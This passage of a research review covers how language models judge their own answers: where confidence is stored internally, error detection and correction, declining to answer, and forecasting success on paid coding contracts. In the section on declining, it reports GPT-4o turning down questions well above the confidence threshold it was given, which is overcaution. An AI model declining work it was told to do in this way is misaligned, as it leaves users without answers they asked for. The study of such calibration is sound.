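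### A judgement stored at the line break

In the steering test, the researchers computed a direction that separates high ratings from low ones and added it to the hidden state of one token at a time. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of about 60. Adding it at the colon just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35, and adding it at the token right after the line break had no effect. This order of layers suggests that the judgement forms at the line break and later moves to the colon.

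The patching test replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which reduced high ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break in a single layer recovered part of the rating.

To test whether the restored state contained only the answer, the researchers copied the line break's state from one question to another. States from low-confidence answers lowered high ratings, and states from high-confidence answers raised low ones. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the state contains more than the content of a particular answer.

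Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. When the final token, a colon, could not attend to the question or the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. The model therefore does not compute the rating at the final token directly from the question and answer.

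Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one, and their results leave room for others. In the longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that the judgement passes through the more than one hundred instruction tokens in between, but those tokens could also attend to the answer and add to the judgement.

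The swaps also can't rule out that the rating reflects the question's difficulty, because a state copied from a hard question may carry information about that question as well as its answer. Better evidence comes from the token just before the answer, when the model has read the question but written nothing. Steering there did not change the later rating, and a probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break. The rating therefore seems to depend mostly on the answer.

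Six measures of output probability together explained 10% of the variance in the confidence rating, so the rating is not a simple summary of output probability. But it predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared to 0.75.

The model's state at the line break is the same whether the model wrote the answer or a researcher pasted it into the prompt. Like P(True), the judgement therefore needs no private record of how the model produced the answer.

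### Catching and correcting mistakes

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests whether the same hidden state predicts which mistakes a model will catch. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, then judged each answer Y or N. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

A probe at the line break learned to predict these verdicts. The table shows how strongly its score correlated with four other quantities:

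| Quantity | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the later verdict, log *P*(Y) − log *P*(N) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.46 | does not apply |
| Output probability of the answer | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The correlation is strongest for the verdict partly because the researchers trained the probe on it. The correlation is still informative because the line break comes before the instruction to verify. It shows that the model has largely settled on a verdict before the prompt asks for one. Stated confidence reflects the same judgement less closely.

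The lower correlation with correctness means that the probe mostly detects the model's opinion of its answer, which is often mistaken. Acceptance rates of 98% and 68% imply a correlation of about 0.44 between the plain verdict and correctness, almost the same as the probe's 0.46. The probe therefore gives no sign of better access to the truth than the verdict itself. (A yes-or-no quantity like correctness also tends to have lower correlations than a graded one, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.46 is partly an artefact.)

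Output probability was barely better than chance at predicting which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject. Its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.96 for the probe. Among wrong answers, output probability was also unrelated to the probe's score.

To test causation, the researchers measured error detection with

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted),

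where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d*′ of 0. On 1,000 questions, Gemma's *d*′ was 1.17. Averaging out the answer's tokens reduced it to 0.09, and restoring the line break's state raised it to 0.89, about 74% of the way back.

Removing the information at the line break alone had no effect, however, because the last token of the answer carries much the same signal. At layer 27, *d*′ was 0.82 after removing the information at the answer's last token and 0.31 after removing it at both tokens. The model can therefore retrieve its judgement from at least two places, including the line break.

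When Gemma had a chance to answer again, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Only about a third of the changed wrong answers became right, whether or not the model had rejected them first. Stated confidence barely predicted which of them would become right (AUROC 0.52), and the model's internal state at the line break predicted this only modestly (0.61).

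The paper takes this as evidence that the model represents whether it can fix a mistake. The AUROC was much higher, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the wrong answers came from GPT-4o. But Gemma could already answer most of those questions correctly, so whether it fixes the mistake depends largely on whether it can answer the question at all, and the probe may have been detecting the question's difficulty.

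### Declining to answer

A model could report low confidence and still answer every question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects what models do. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four answer options. They recorded the output probability of each chosen option, adjusted it to match observed accuracy, and separately asked for a confidence rating. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

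In the first round, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. In the second, it was allowed to decline, and it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its adjusted output probability from the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than the questions' difficulty did. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the answer choices shuffled. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

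To change how often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer, the researchers steered it at the last token of the prompt. They built the steering direction from trials that differed in how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

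This is strong evidence that information at that token controls whether the model declines to answer, but less clear evidence that the information is confidence. The direction depends partly on the probability of the fifth option, so it may include a simple tendency to choose that option. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering. Since the model declines when the fifth option is the most probable, that shift is almost the same as the decision itself.

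They also changed the rule for declining, by telling GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was

*T* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, *T* is about 46%. GPT-4o therefore declined half the time even when its confidence was well above the threshold it had been given. It followed the instruction in the right direction but was far too cautious.

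In all four models, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for output probability and difficulty. Yet stated confidence was worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Something that influences the confidence rating also seems to influence the choice to decline, whether or not the rating is accurate.

The researchers then looked inside Gemma for better information about correctness. A linear probe on the token just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for output probability. After accounting for the two confidence measures, the remaining correctness information predicted whether Gemma declined to answer only at chance level (0.51). The researchers conclude that the model acts on its confidence and has no privileged access to whether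 its answers are correct.

That conclusion covers one model and a linear probe applied before the answer. The study did not run the same test at the line break after the answer, where the trivia experiments found the model's judgement of its finished answer. The different locations make sense, because a model has to choose between answering and declining before it writes anything, but it can take its answer into account when it rates its confidence.

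### Forecasts when failure is costly

The models faced no penalty for declining in that study. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, added explicit rewards and penalties. They used Python tasks that a program marks by running tests. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Only the Claude models became better forecasters as their general ability increased.

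The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so accepting a contract pays on average only if the chance of success is above one half. Half of the tasks were solvable. If a model accepts a share *h* of the solvable tasks and a share *f* of the others, its average profit per contract is

(*h* − *f*) ÷ 2 dollars.

A model that chooses perfectly earns 50 cents per contract, and one that accepts everything earns nothing. An overconfident model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the others would earn 5 cents per contract. If it required higher confidence and accepted 70% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the others, it would earn 17.5 cents, even if it ranked the tasks in the same order as before.

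With its earlier successes and failures in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. After nine contracts, every model still forecast success more than half the time on average.

The solvable tasks in the contracts came from 271 that all the original models had solved, and the others came from 193 that none had solved. A forecast based only on difficulty common to all the models could therefore be perfect, so the contracts did not test privileged self-knowledge.

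Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts. But the models had to state each forecast right before the decision, so they could base the decision on the number they had just written. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for ratings and decisions separately, models often passed on questions they had rated 90 or more.

Working on a task did not reliably improve the forecasts either. In another experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls each, and updated their forecasts after every call. Only four distinguished success from failure significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned did no better than the others.

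### Passing a question to a teammate

If a model's words are an unreliable guide to its confidence, its choices might be a better one. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with the Delegate Game, in which the model never rates its confidence. The model sees how a fictional teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. The study tested 17 models, the newest from August 2025, on difficult science questions and factual questions.

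A model could do fairly well by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which removes the effect of such cues. For a single cue *z*, the partial correlation between *x* and *y* is

[*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) × *r*(*yz*)] ÷ √[(1 − *r*(*xz*)²) × (1 − *r*(*yz*)²)].

Let *x* be whether the model was right when it had to answer, *y* whether it chooses to answer in the game, and *z* how easy the question looks. If *x* and *y* correlate at 0.40 and each correlates at 0.50 with *z*, the partial correlation between *x* and *y* controlling for *z* is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20, so how easy the question looks accounts for half of the apparent self-knowledge.

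After controlling for topic, length and similar cues, the highest partial correlation between the choice to answer and correctness was 0.3. The choice correlated more strongly with the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. As with declining, the choices followed the model's confidence more closely than its correctness. The output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75.

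Surface cues often predicted the choices as well as these internal measures did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing on a question were associated with right answers instead of wrong ones. For example, several models passed on questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on them.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose well enough to beat both its own accuracy and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. The other models failed partly because their threshold for passing was poorly placed. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too often, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash not often enough, according to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game. In newer models, the choice to answer or pass was generally more closely linked to correctness, so current models may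 do better.

### From trivia to counting

Only Barkan and colleagues worked entirely with checkable tasks. The studies of error detection and declining used factual questions, except for one test of whether one sentence follows from another. The Delegate Game used both factual and science questions. Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on math problems and found that the line break played the same role, so the stored judgement is not limited to trivia. They also found the judgement in Qwen2.5-7B and in a reasoning model.

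The judgement may be much less useful for counting, though. A model can recognize that a name is the wrong answer to a trivia question even if it failed to recall the right one. But 12 is a plausible length for a list, so the model would need to count again to have something to compare it with. The small models that accepted planted arithmetic errors had no second result to compare with in the layers where they checked the text. A model might therefore store high confidence in a wrong count.

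Researchers could test this with Qwen2.5-32B, which often answers 12 for lists of eleven words. They could paste the answer "12" after a list of eleven words and a list of twelve, copy the model's internal state at the line break from the shorter list to the longer one, and ask for a confidence rating. A drop in the rating might only mean that the model finds lists of eleven hard. To check, they could repeat the copy from the same eleven-word list with "11" pasted after it. If the rating didn't drop this time, difficulty could not explain the first drop, and the model would be using information about the error itself.
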